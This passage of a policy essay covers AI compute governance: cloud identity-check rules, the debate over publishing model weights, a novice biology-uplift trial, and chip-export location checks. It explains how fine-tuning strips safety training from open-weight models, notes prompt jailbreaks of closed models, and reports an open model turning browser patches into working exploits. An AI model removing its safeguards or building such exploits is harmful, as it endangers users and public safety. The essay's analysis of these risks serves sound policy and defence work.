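| 10^23 | 69,000 | 2.3 hours | $139,000 | Biden's order, for biological models |

Few organisations can spend $139 million on one training run, and those that do negotiate with a sales team that already wants to know who is paying. An identity check at that level of spending affects perhaps a few dozen customers, while Amazon's cloud business alone has millions.

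### The Commerce Department's cloud rule

The rule that the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed on January 29, 2024 had no such limit. *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that the rule combined two orders with different aims. The older order, signed by President Trump in January 2021, concerned foreign hackers who rent American servers. To carry out that order, the rule would have required every American provider of rented servers, storage and networks to verify the identity of its foreign account holders, however little they spent.

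The AI part came from Biden's order. A provider would have had to report any deal with a foreign person that could lead to the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included being aware of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid this duty by choosing not to investigate. The order's provisional test for such models was more than 10^26 operations, on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. By the H100 figure above, such a cluster would need about 100,000 chips, so a customer with 30,000 could have passed 10^26 operations by training for longer, without meeting the test.

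BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, noted that other industries already do such checks against fraud, theft and terrorism. The lack of a minimum size also suited the older aim of stopping hackers, who may need only one cheap server. But the rule also covered a wide range of ordinary internet services. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, an analysis by another law firm, these included proxy services, which pass on a user's traffic under a different address, and the services that look up website names. Providers would have needed audits and government approval for their identification programmes, and would have faced civil and criminal penalties for violations.

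Much of this burden would have fallen on companies that have nothing to do with AI. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include web hosts, domain registries and cloud providers, filed a response of almost 40 pages, *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Most of the coalition's members are small or medium-sized businesses, which cannot spread the cost of a compliance department over millions of accounts as Amazon can.

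The Commerce rule would have required Americans to identify themselves too, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking everyone. Someone who hosts a dissident website may be in danger if a record links the site to their name and address, whether or not anyone trains an AI model. A check that starts at 10^26 operations creates no such record. The surveillance objection to the Commerce rule is therefore much stronger than the one to Egan and Heim's scheme, although both are called know-your-customer.

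### Vetoed, lapsed and stalled

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a model above the bill's threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. On December 19, 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues from both parties introduced S.5616, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models and imposed know-your-customer duties on companies that sell or rent out large amounts of AI hardware. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later, and Romney retired from the Senate.

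President Trump repealed Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The repeal removed the basis for the AI reports in the Commerce rule but left the 2021 order on foreign hackers in place. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, still describes the rule as proposed. The rule appears to have stalled at that stage.

Commerce has since used export controls. In May 2025 it warned companies that they may need a licence if they know that somebody will use restricted chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In March 2026 it withdrew a far broader draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

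California's SB 53, which became law in 2025 after the order had ended, uses the same 10^26 threshold to decide which developers must meet transparency duties, but it does not require cloud companies to identify anyone. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California carries out the law to matter well beyond the state.

### Frontier models below the line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave the best evidence so far on whether the threshold is set at the right level. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had assumed far more, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, confirmed that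 the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training through trial and reward, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post.

A competent developer could therefore train a leading model without reaching the threshold, spending less than $139 million on renting computing power. Egan and Heim had expected almost all customers to fall far below the threshold and a few developers to fall far above it. That was reasonable in 2023, but some frontier training now falls below the threshold.

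This conclusion has two limits. First, "most" allows for exceptions, which may include the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, works from a guess of 3 × 10^26 operations for Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Second, a cloud company measures something different from what Kaplan reported. It counts all the chip-hours a customer rents, including failed attempts and experiments, and Egan and Heim put that total at two to four times the training run itself. The company could therefore measure 8 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 operations for a model that took 4 × 10^25 to train.

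Even so, the amount of training is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan's post is mainly about pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, but scored 137 on a capabilities index where o3 scored 149. Faisal notes that a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

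The research behind better models is even harder to detect. According to Scher (2026) in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which draws on earlier work by Peter Barnett, about half of the algorithmic innovations that went into two leading open models took less than the capacity of eight H100s to develop. That is around 10^21 operations in total, which would cost about $1,400 at the rent assumed above. An identity check that covered purchases that small would have to cover practically everyone.

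### How safety advocates could respond

One answer is to lower the threshold. Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews from the start, partly because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues want identity checks as part of a system that could pause AI development worldwide. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), they propose adjusting the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with fewer operations.

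The difficulty is that a threshold lowered to keep pace with the technology would soon subject many more buyers to identity checks. Suppose, as an invented example, that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After four years, the threshold would be about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Renting that much computing at the same price would cost roughly $1.7 million, which many universities and start-ups can spend.

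A similar argument has already begun over rules for developers. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25, warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The claim looks exaggerated for now, since a run of that size still costs millions of dollars, but Sacks was warning about the bill's future reach.

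Another answer is to count all the computing a customer uses for research instead of the size of any one run. Scher points out that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group trying to advance the most capable AI still needs a lot of chips. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so doubling the computing speeds up progress by about 37 percent with the same researchers. Tadepalli concludes that this favours rules on research computing. But a cloud company cannot easily tell research from other work. Any business that ran 8,000 H100s for a year would pass 10^26 operations, even if it only used them to answer customers' questions.

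In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose avoiding this problem by having AI companies disclose how they divide their computing between research, customers and other uses, with an independent auditor verifying the figures. Kaplan prefers to test models directly, including for the ability to evade safety monitoring, and would place outside auditors inside the laboratories. Both approaches would largely preserve ordinary customers' anonymity, but neither would help find unknown developers, which was a main purpose of the identity check. Cloud companies also cannot test a model that a customer has not yet trained.

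Cloud companies could settle part of this dispute by using their billing records to count the customers who use more than 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations a year. The counts would show how many customers each threshold would affect, but not how many of them are dangerous.

### What banks spend and what they catch

Banks have decades of experience with identity checks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial-crime compliance cost $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022. Banks check every customer, so a scheme for a few dozen buyers of computing power would cost very little by comparison. The Commerce rule, however, would have been much closer to the banking model.

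The benefits of banks' identity checks are hard to measure, and the available figures are discouraging. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 percent, and probably about 0.2 percent, of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group with an interest in lighter rules, surveyed large American banks in 2018 and found that police followed up on a median of 4 percent of their reports of suspicious activity. Neither figure includes criminals deterred by the checks, and nobody knows how many there are.

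Banking also shows how people get around a threshold. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, but regulators hardly enforced the rule for more than a decade. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and more customers evaded it by splitting their deposits into smaller sums. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

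Other buyers hide their identities behind companies. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and wrote to thousands of firms that set up companies for clients. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and about a fifth asked for none. Egan and Heim hoped that a new American register of companies' true owners would make it harder to hide this way, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

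A threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs is harder to evade than a $10,000 threshold for money launderers. Very large training runs work best on thousands of chips wired together in one place, and it is hard to split such an order among many small accounts without anyone noticing. This advantage shrinks as the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls.

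## Restrictions on publishing model weights, 2023 to 2026

Identity checks on the largest buyers of computing power would miss anyone who downloads a finished model instead of training one, so many safety advocates also want limits on which models a developer may publish. The question became pressing in early 2023, when Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers only and somebody leaked the weights to the public within about a week. That July, Meta put the next version, Llama 2, online for almost anyone to download.

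### Removable safeguards and permanent releases

Someone who runs downloaded weights avoids the filters and account checks on the developer's servers. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which a user can undo by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples.

Safety training is easy to remove from a model whose weights are public. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, a submission from the think tank CNAS, explained that safety training mostly teaches a model not to use a capability and leaves the capability in place. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report that a small number of harmful examples can still undo safety training. Their account carries some weight because Z.AI, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models, co-wrote it with the safety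 organisation Concordia AI. They add that ordinary users need no technical skill, since one competent team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else.

People also get around the safeguards of closed models, usually with cleverly worded prompts. But the company running the model can see many of these attempts and improve its filters, and it can fix a serious flaw for every user at once. The publisher of an open model can release a corrected version, but it cannot recall the old one or make people switch. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

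### Private use, and the other reasons to defend open weights

Digital-rights organisations argue that open weights let small companies, universities and charities build on models they could never afford to train, which reduces the dominance of a few large firms. They also argue that open weights let outsiders examine the model itself instead of relying on what its developer reports. Their other argument is that publishing weights may be a form of speech, although the encryption cases leave that uncertain.

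The remaining argument is about privacy. A person who runs a model on their own machine does not send their questions to anyone. A doctor can ask about a patient, a journalist can search a source's documents and a dissident can translate a pamphlet without leaving a company with a record that police or hackers could later obtain. If the law takes that option away, these people must either stop using AI for such work or use a service that can identify them and read and store their prompts. A limit on open weights therefore has the effect of a surveillance measure, even if nobody intends it as one, because it pushes users towards the companies that the other disputes in this field are about.

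The strength of this effect depends on where the limit is set. A rule that covered only the largest open models, which hardly anyone runs at home, would not affect models that fit on a laptop. But the size needed for a given ability keeps shrinking, so a rule based on what a model can do would eventually cover laptop models too.

Safety advocates accept that private use has value. Withers grants that many people have legitimate reasons to want a model nobody monitors, but objects that such a model is also especially useful to criminals and hostile states. Both sides are describing the same lack of monitoring. Evidence about misuse can show the harm this privacy allows, but not how much privacy a society should give up.

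### The NTIA consultation of 2024

In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, took on the study. In February 2024 it asked the public about the risks and benefits of such models and how the government should respond, and it received 332 comments.

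*Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024) is a letter to the Commerce Secretary from 47 organisations and academics. Mozilla and CDT coordinated it, and the free-market think tank R Street published it. The signatories wanted policy to rest on clear evidence of marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what closed models and older tools already allow. For example, anyone claiming that open models help people spread disinformation would have to compare them with closed image generators and Photoshop. The signatories conceded that openness may sometimes make risks worse. They warned that broad export controls could be impractical and might unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue, citing the *Junger* and *Bernstein* decisions on encryption code.

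In a joint comment, the ACLU (2024), the National Fair Housing Alliance and two other civil-rights groups focused instead on harms from software that already screens tenants, ranks job applicants and scores families for child-welfare investigations. They said that independent auditors often cannot get access to these systems, and that open weights would help, especially together with the training data. But they did not want an exemption for open models, and said an employer who uses one to judge applicants should have to audit it like any other model.

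Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, judged that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks. They also made the most important concession from that side, that open image generators had measurably increased the spread of computer-generated child sexual abuse material, and said they knew of no decisive solution. This is the consultation's clearest example of harm that open weights had already caused, and it had little to do with the catastrophes that motivated the executive order.

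Withers argued on national-security grounds that chip export controls make it harder for Chinese laboratories to train large models, but that a laboratory that can download an American model doesn't need the chips to train one itself. This was a natural view in 2024, because the strongest open models came from Meta, an American company.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. The agency considered restricting weights, simply promoting openness, or monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and chose the last. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* keeps open the option of restricting "certain classes of model weights in the future". The government would collect evidence, including on how quickly open models catch up with closed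 ones, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance, and only then decide whether to limit access.

The Open Technology Institute and the consumer group Public Knowledge welcomed the result. But NTIA had noticed that under its plan, the evidence to justify restricting a model might arrive only after people had downloaded it, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. That delay may be tolerable when small harms come first, since a government can learn from the early cases, but it is much more worrying when the risk is a biological weapon.

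### California's SB 1047

While NTIA was reading its comments, California's legislature was debating SB 1047, which would have placed duties on developers before they released a model. Besides requiring customer checks for computing clusters, the bill covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. These developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant disasters such as mass deaths from a weapon or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure. CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored the bill.

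Two of these duties worried open developers most. Developers can't shut down a copy on a stranger's computer, so legislators amended the shutdown duty to cover only copies that the developer still controlled. The second duty was harder to fix, because it kept a developer responsible for the risk from altered versions of its model unless the person altering it spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Removing the safeguards costs a tiny fraction of that, so a careful developer would have had to assume that somebody would do it and ask whether the model was safe to publish without them. Safety advocates saw this as the right question, but open developers saw legal exposure for the acts of strangers, which a company with a closed model could largely prevent.

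EFF prefers rules on harmful uses to rules on the tool, which is a reason to oppose bills like SB 1047. Its 2023 objection to licensing applies less well to SB 1047, because the final bill required no licence. Mozilla, Hugging Face and the open research group EleutherAI sent legislators comments about the bill's effect on open development. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded after the amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

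Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This objection had little to do with openness, but it has held up well. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the biggest open model of the time, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so it fell below the bill's threshold of 10^26. If most of the Claude models of 2026 also fell below it, as Anthropic's chief scientist reports, the threshold would have missed many of the systems it was written for.

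### Marginal risk, applied to biological weapons

The coalition letter and NTIA relied on a test from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Kapoor and colleagues borrowed it from computer security, where analysts describe an attack in detail before deciding how to defend against it. The right-hand column of the table applies the test's six steps to biological weapons, using what Kapoor and colleagues and NTIA knew in 2024.

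| Step | The question | Biological weapons in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with which resources? | A person or small group without laboratory training tries to make a known pathogen |
| 2. Existing risk | How likely is this without open models? | Scientific papers and websites already contain much of the information |
| 3. Existing defences | What stands in the way now? | Laboratory skill, equipment, materials and criminal law |
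| 4. Marginal risk | What does an open model add to a search engine or a closed model? | Two studies found no significant advantage over the internet |
| 5. New defences | How easily could society counter the added risk? | Sellers of synthetic DNA could screen orders and customers more strictly |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions does the answer depend on? | Practical skill stays hard to acquire, and models stay poor at teaching it |

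The first step matters because an analysis that does not specify the attacker can reach almost any conclusion. A trained virologist gains little from a model that explains the basics, and a government with a weapons programme can train its own model. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of different misuses and found six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it does not establish a marginal risk by itself.

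Using this test, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open image generator to a particular victim and run it on an ordinary laptop.

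The marginal risk framework can also miss risk that builds up over many releases. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if a future model would add to the danger from models already published. This is sensible for a single decision, since restricting a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already online. But each new model raises the baseline for the next, so ten small increases can add up to a risk nobody would have accepted in one step. Tse and colleagues make this point and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. The framework does not weigh risks against benefits either, so even a complete analysis does not settle whether to publish a model.

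The RAND and OpenAI studies in the fourth row compared people's written plans and answers with and without a language model. Neither tested whether anyone could carry out the work, which most experts saw as the real obstacle.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the first group had about as much help as someone using an equally capable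 open model.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes. The participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

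The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding against 55.3 percent, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. They also grew the cells about six days faster and, on average, got further through the tasks before getting stuck. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching someone else do them.

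The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect, though its result appears to support critics of restrictions, since the models of mid-2025 did not enable novices to make viruses. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group to finish, but under 7 percent did, which left few successes to compare. They calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62, a large enough increase to matter a great deal.

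The result is also weak evidence about later models. Much of the difficulty participants had in 2025 came from the models' own mistakes. In the DNA task, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models and specialised biology tools reduce such errors. People may also get better at using these systems; four in ten participants with AI never uploaded a photograph to the model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. However, the trial left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would stop many would-be attackers before the first task.

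### How far open models trail closed ones

How long results like these stay relevant depends on how fast open models improve. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open models lag behind closed ones. He takes an open model's score on a general index of ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The closed model whose score it matched dates from September 2026, a year after the novices' laboratory work ended.

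Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at a little over four months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis from the research group Epoch AI, puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

| Measure | Best open model | Lag behind closed models | Source |
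|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, American open models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |
| Length of tasks completed | Several models | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

All of these figures may understate the distance to the true frontier, because laboratories can reach a level of capability privately before they sell it. The figures also depend on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and that gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

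In 2024 Withers expected the gap to widen as training costs rose and the leading laboratories kept more of their methods secret. It has not widened so far. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was slightly closer. But Chinese companies have since replaced Meta as the publishers of the best open models, and an American law limiting publication would not bind them as it would have bound Meta. To keep their models away from Americans, the government would have to stop people from downloading them or companies from hosting them, which would restrict readers and users instead of publishers.

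Open models, which can be used without supervision, will probably match today's supervised closed models in three to seven months. Safety advocates can treat that gap as the time they have to prepare defences, as RAND's Sytsma recommends. Critics of restrictions can instead conclude that holding back a model gains only a few months, which does not justify the loss of privacy and competition. Which view is right depends on how much defenders can do in that time.

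In cybersecurity, a judgement about marginal risk can quickly go out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had used open models to find security flaws automatically. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, another Epoch AI study, tested GLM-5.3 on the browser Firefox. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its public code some time before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The victim only has to click a single link for such an attack to work. The study is direct evidence of a capability that nobody can withdraw now that the model's weights are public. It does not document any crimes, however, and faster updates would give attackers less time to exploit the flaws.

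Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds and defends open models, revisited his earlier view of their cyber risks that October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after a wave of serious security flaws known as "Black October". He describes the wave as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but he also thinks the strain on emergency responders looks like a sign that the response system is working as it should. Many kinds of AI-assisted work uncovered the flaws, so they do not show how much open weights in particular contributed. Defenders use open models too, as Hugging Face did when it could not get commercial models to help investigate its break-in.

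### Restrictions since 2025

The Biden administration issued the first American controls on model weights in January 2025, in its last days. The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models.

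Officials in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla, which had campaigned against a ban. Senate negotiators have since discussed a power to block unsafe models, which would matter more for open models than for closed ones. If the government misjudged a closed model, it could order the company to withdraw it later, but it could block an open model effectively only before release. Officials would therefore have a reason to refuse permission in doubtful cases, which is what free-speech lawyers fear about any system of advance permission.

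The European Union has gone further than the United States, though it has not banned publishing model weights. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act exempts open models from some documentation requirements unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, and report serious incidents. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks becomes its legal provider, which divides responsibility more narrowly than SB 1047 would have. In China, a national standards committee has called on developers and open-source communities to define prohibited uses and warn users about risks.

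### Filtering, staged release and testing

Some designs would reduce the danger of an open model without keeping it from the public. The most promising one removes dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it and an attacker has no hidden knowledge to uncover.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (small by current standards) from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove texts relevant to biological weapons. They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of the missing material. These models resisted for as many as 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, and did no worse on unrelated subjects. By comparison, Tse and colleagues cite research in which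 as few as ten unrelated examples were enough to defeat the best methods for making a finished model forget something.

Results vary with the filter. In an Anthropic experiment the same year, filtering lowered a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, removing about a third of its margin over the 25 percent expected from guessing. Filtering also cannot stop a model from reasoning about missing information that a user supplies in the prompt or that the model finds on the web. It is also unclear how a developer could filter out the ability to attack computers, because the knowledge of code that helps a programmer fix a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it.

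Filtering is the easiest of these designs to accept on civil-liberties grounds, because nobody has to identify themselves, no company reads users' prompts, and the finished model still runs on a private machine. It does disadvantage biologists who need the missing knowledge. Support already comes from different sides of the open-weights debate. EleutherAI, which publishes open models, carried out the *Deep Ignorance* study with the British government's AI Security Institute, and Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available. This support is for voluntary filtering. A law requiring developers to leave out particular scientific texts would raise the free-speech question again.

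In a staged release, a developer gives a small group access first and widens access as it learns more. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing larger versions over nine months. Z.AI also staged its 2026 release of GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then opened it to customers through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders a head start but did not make the model harmless, since Lee used it to attack Firefox. How much the head start helped is unknown, because nobody has counted the flaws that partners fixed during it.

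A staged release also begins with an identity check, because someone must decide who is trustworthy in the early stages. This check is temporary and applies to a small group, and a permanent one would be more troubling. Tse and colleagues observe that once weights are public, the sites that distribute them become the natural place to check customers' identities and monitor use. If Hugging Face had to record who downloads each model, people could still run a model privately but could no longer obtain it anonymously.

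Testing before release has the broadest support, provided that the tests fit open models. Users can train an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests, so checking for refusals is not enough. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. To assess marginal risk, they compared this version with existing models. It fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level, and was only slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI treated this as a reason to go ahead with the release.

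Tse and colleagues recommend the same kind of worst-case test, with more scrutiny for models near the frontier and only light checks for weaker ones. On the other side, the coalition letter published by R Street asked the government to work with the open-source community on better standards for testing and release, and Trivedi and Meysenburg wanted common requirements for open and closed models. These positions do not commit the rights groups to a government veto, because independent testing with published results helps everyone decide whether to use a model, and letting an official forbid publication based on the same results would take that decision away from them.

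## Location checks on exported AI chips, 2025 to 2026

Limits on open weights would stop a rival from downloading a finished model, but a rival with enough chips can train its own. The United States therefore restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, but the restriction works only if the chips stay where their buyers say they will. A company in Malaysia can legally buy chips that a company in Shenzhen cannot, and once they arrive, American officials have few ways to find out whether they remain there.

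### The scale of the smuggling

CNAS's median estimate was that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but its model gave a very wide range. A 2025 Financial Times investigation provides a rough check. According to Transformer, it found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. If each chip cost $30,000 to $60,000, that is 17,000 to 33,000 chips, or 67,000 to 133,000 a year at the same pace. Both figures are estimates and they cover different periods, but they suggest that at least tens of thousands of chips are smuggled each year.

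Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer how the trade usually works. A shell company or distributor in a third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000.

American prosecutors have since brought large cases. A 2026 letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee cites a smuggling network that the Justice Department announced it had shut down in December 2025, and charges in March 2026 against three people, including a co-founder of Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Jensen Huang, who had denied in 2025 that there was any evidence of diversion, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.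 Both sides now accept that smuggling happens but disagree about how much of it there is and what to do about it.

### The Chip Security Act

Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, wanted regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill that he and the Republican Bill Huizenga then introduced that May, the *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025), required only location verification at first and left stronger features to a study.

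The bill has changed a great deal since then. The table compares the original with *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version Huizenga filed in June 2026 as a proposed addition to the annual defence bill.

| Subject | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Exported chips must have location verification | Exported chips must have some mechanism that reliably shows whether they have gone to a forbidden destination |
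| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Ways to comply | Location verification only | On-site audits, company attestations, location signals, or another method that Commerce accepts |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory for licensed exporters | At Commerce's discretion |
| Study of stronger features | Includes checking what chips compute and altering smuggled chips | Omits both, but still covers ways to prevent unauthorised use |
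| Stronger features that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Gaming and other consumer hardware | No exemption | Exempt |

Most of these changes favour the chip industry. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, and the technology trade group TechNet objected to "burdensome" tracking requirements and asked for a feasibility review before any mandate. The June 2026 text gives Commerce 210 days to conduct such a review, in consultation with industry, and ties the later requirements to its results. It also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness.

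The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an intermediate version on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. Neither reports any opposition. That version already had the one-year deadline and the choice of methods but still required reports of missing chips, according to the passages quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

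Commerce would choose among the methods and could set different rules for different regions and companies. Attestation would suit large American cloud companies, since it is open to firms that keep continuous control of their chips. Amazon could vouch for the chips in its Singapore data centre without installing anything on them. A small foreign company unfamiliar to US officials would more likely need an audit or a location signal.

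Audits can work well if inspectors choose the chips at random. If a company has sold 100 of its 1,000 chips to a smuggler, an inspector who picks 30 serial numbers at random has about a 96 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. But the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, and Rehman, who supports a pause in AI development, objects that a company expecting a visit can prepare for it. Nuclear inspectors come at short notice for this reason.

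The June text also says that it does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, which disable a chip remotely, or geofences, which stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Nor does it direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security. This gives owners limited protection, because the text does not forbid kill switches and it preserves Commerce's other powers under export law. A future Commerce Secretary could try to use one of those powers to require them.

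On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed. One of the other two bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other concerns chipmaking machines. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law. As of December 4, however, negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Faisal describes a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that the choice of methods remains in the bill. It is not yet known whether the list about kill switches also remains.

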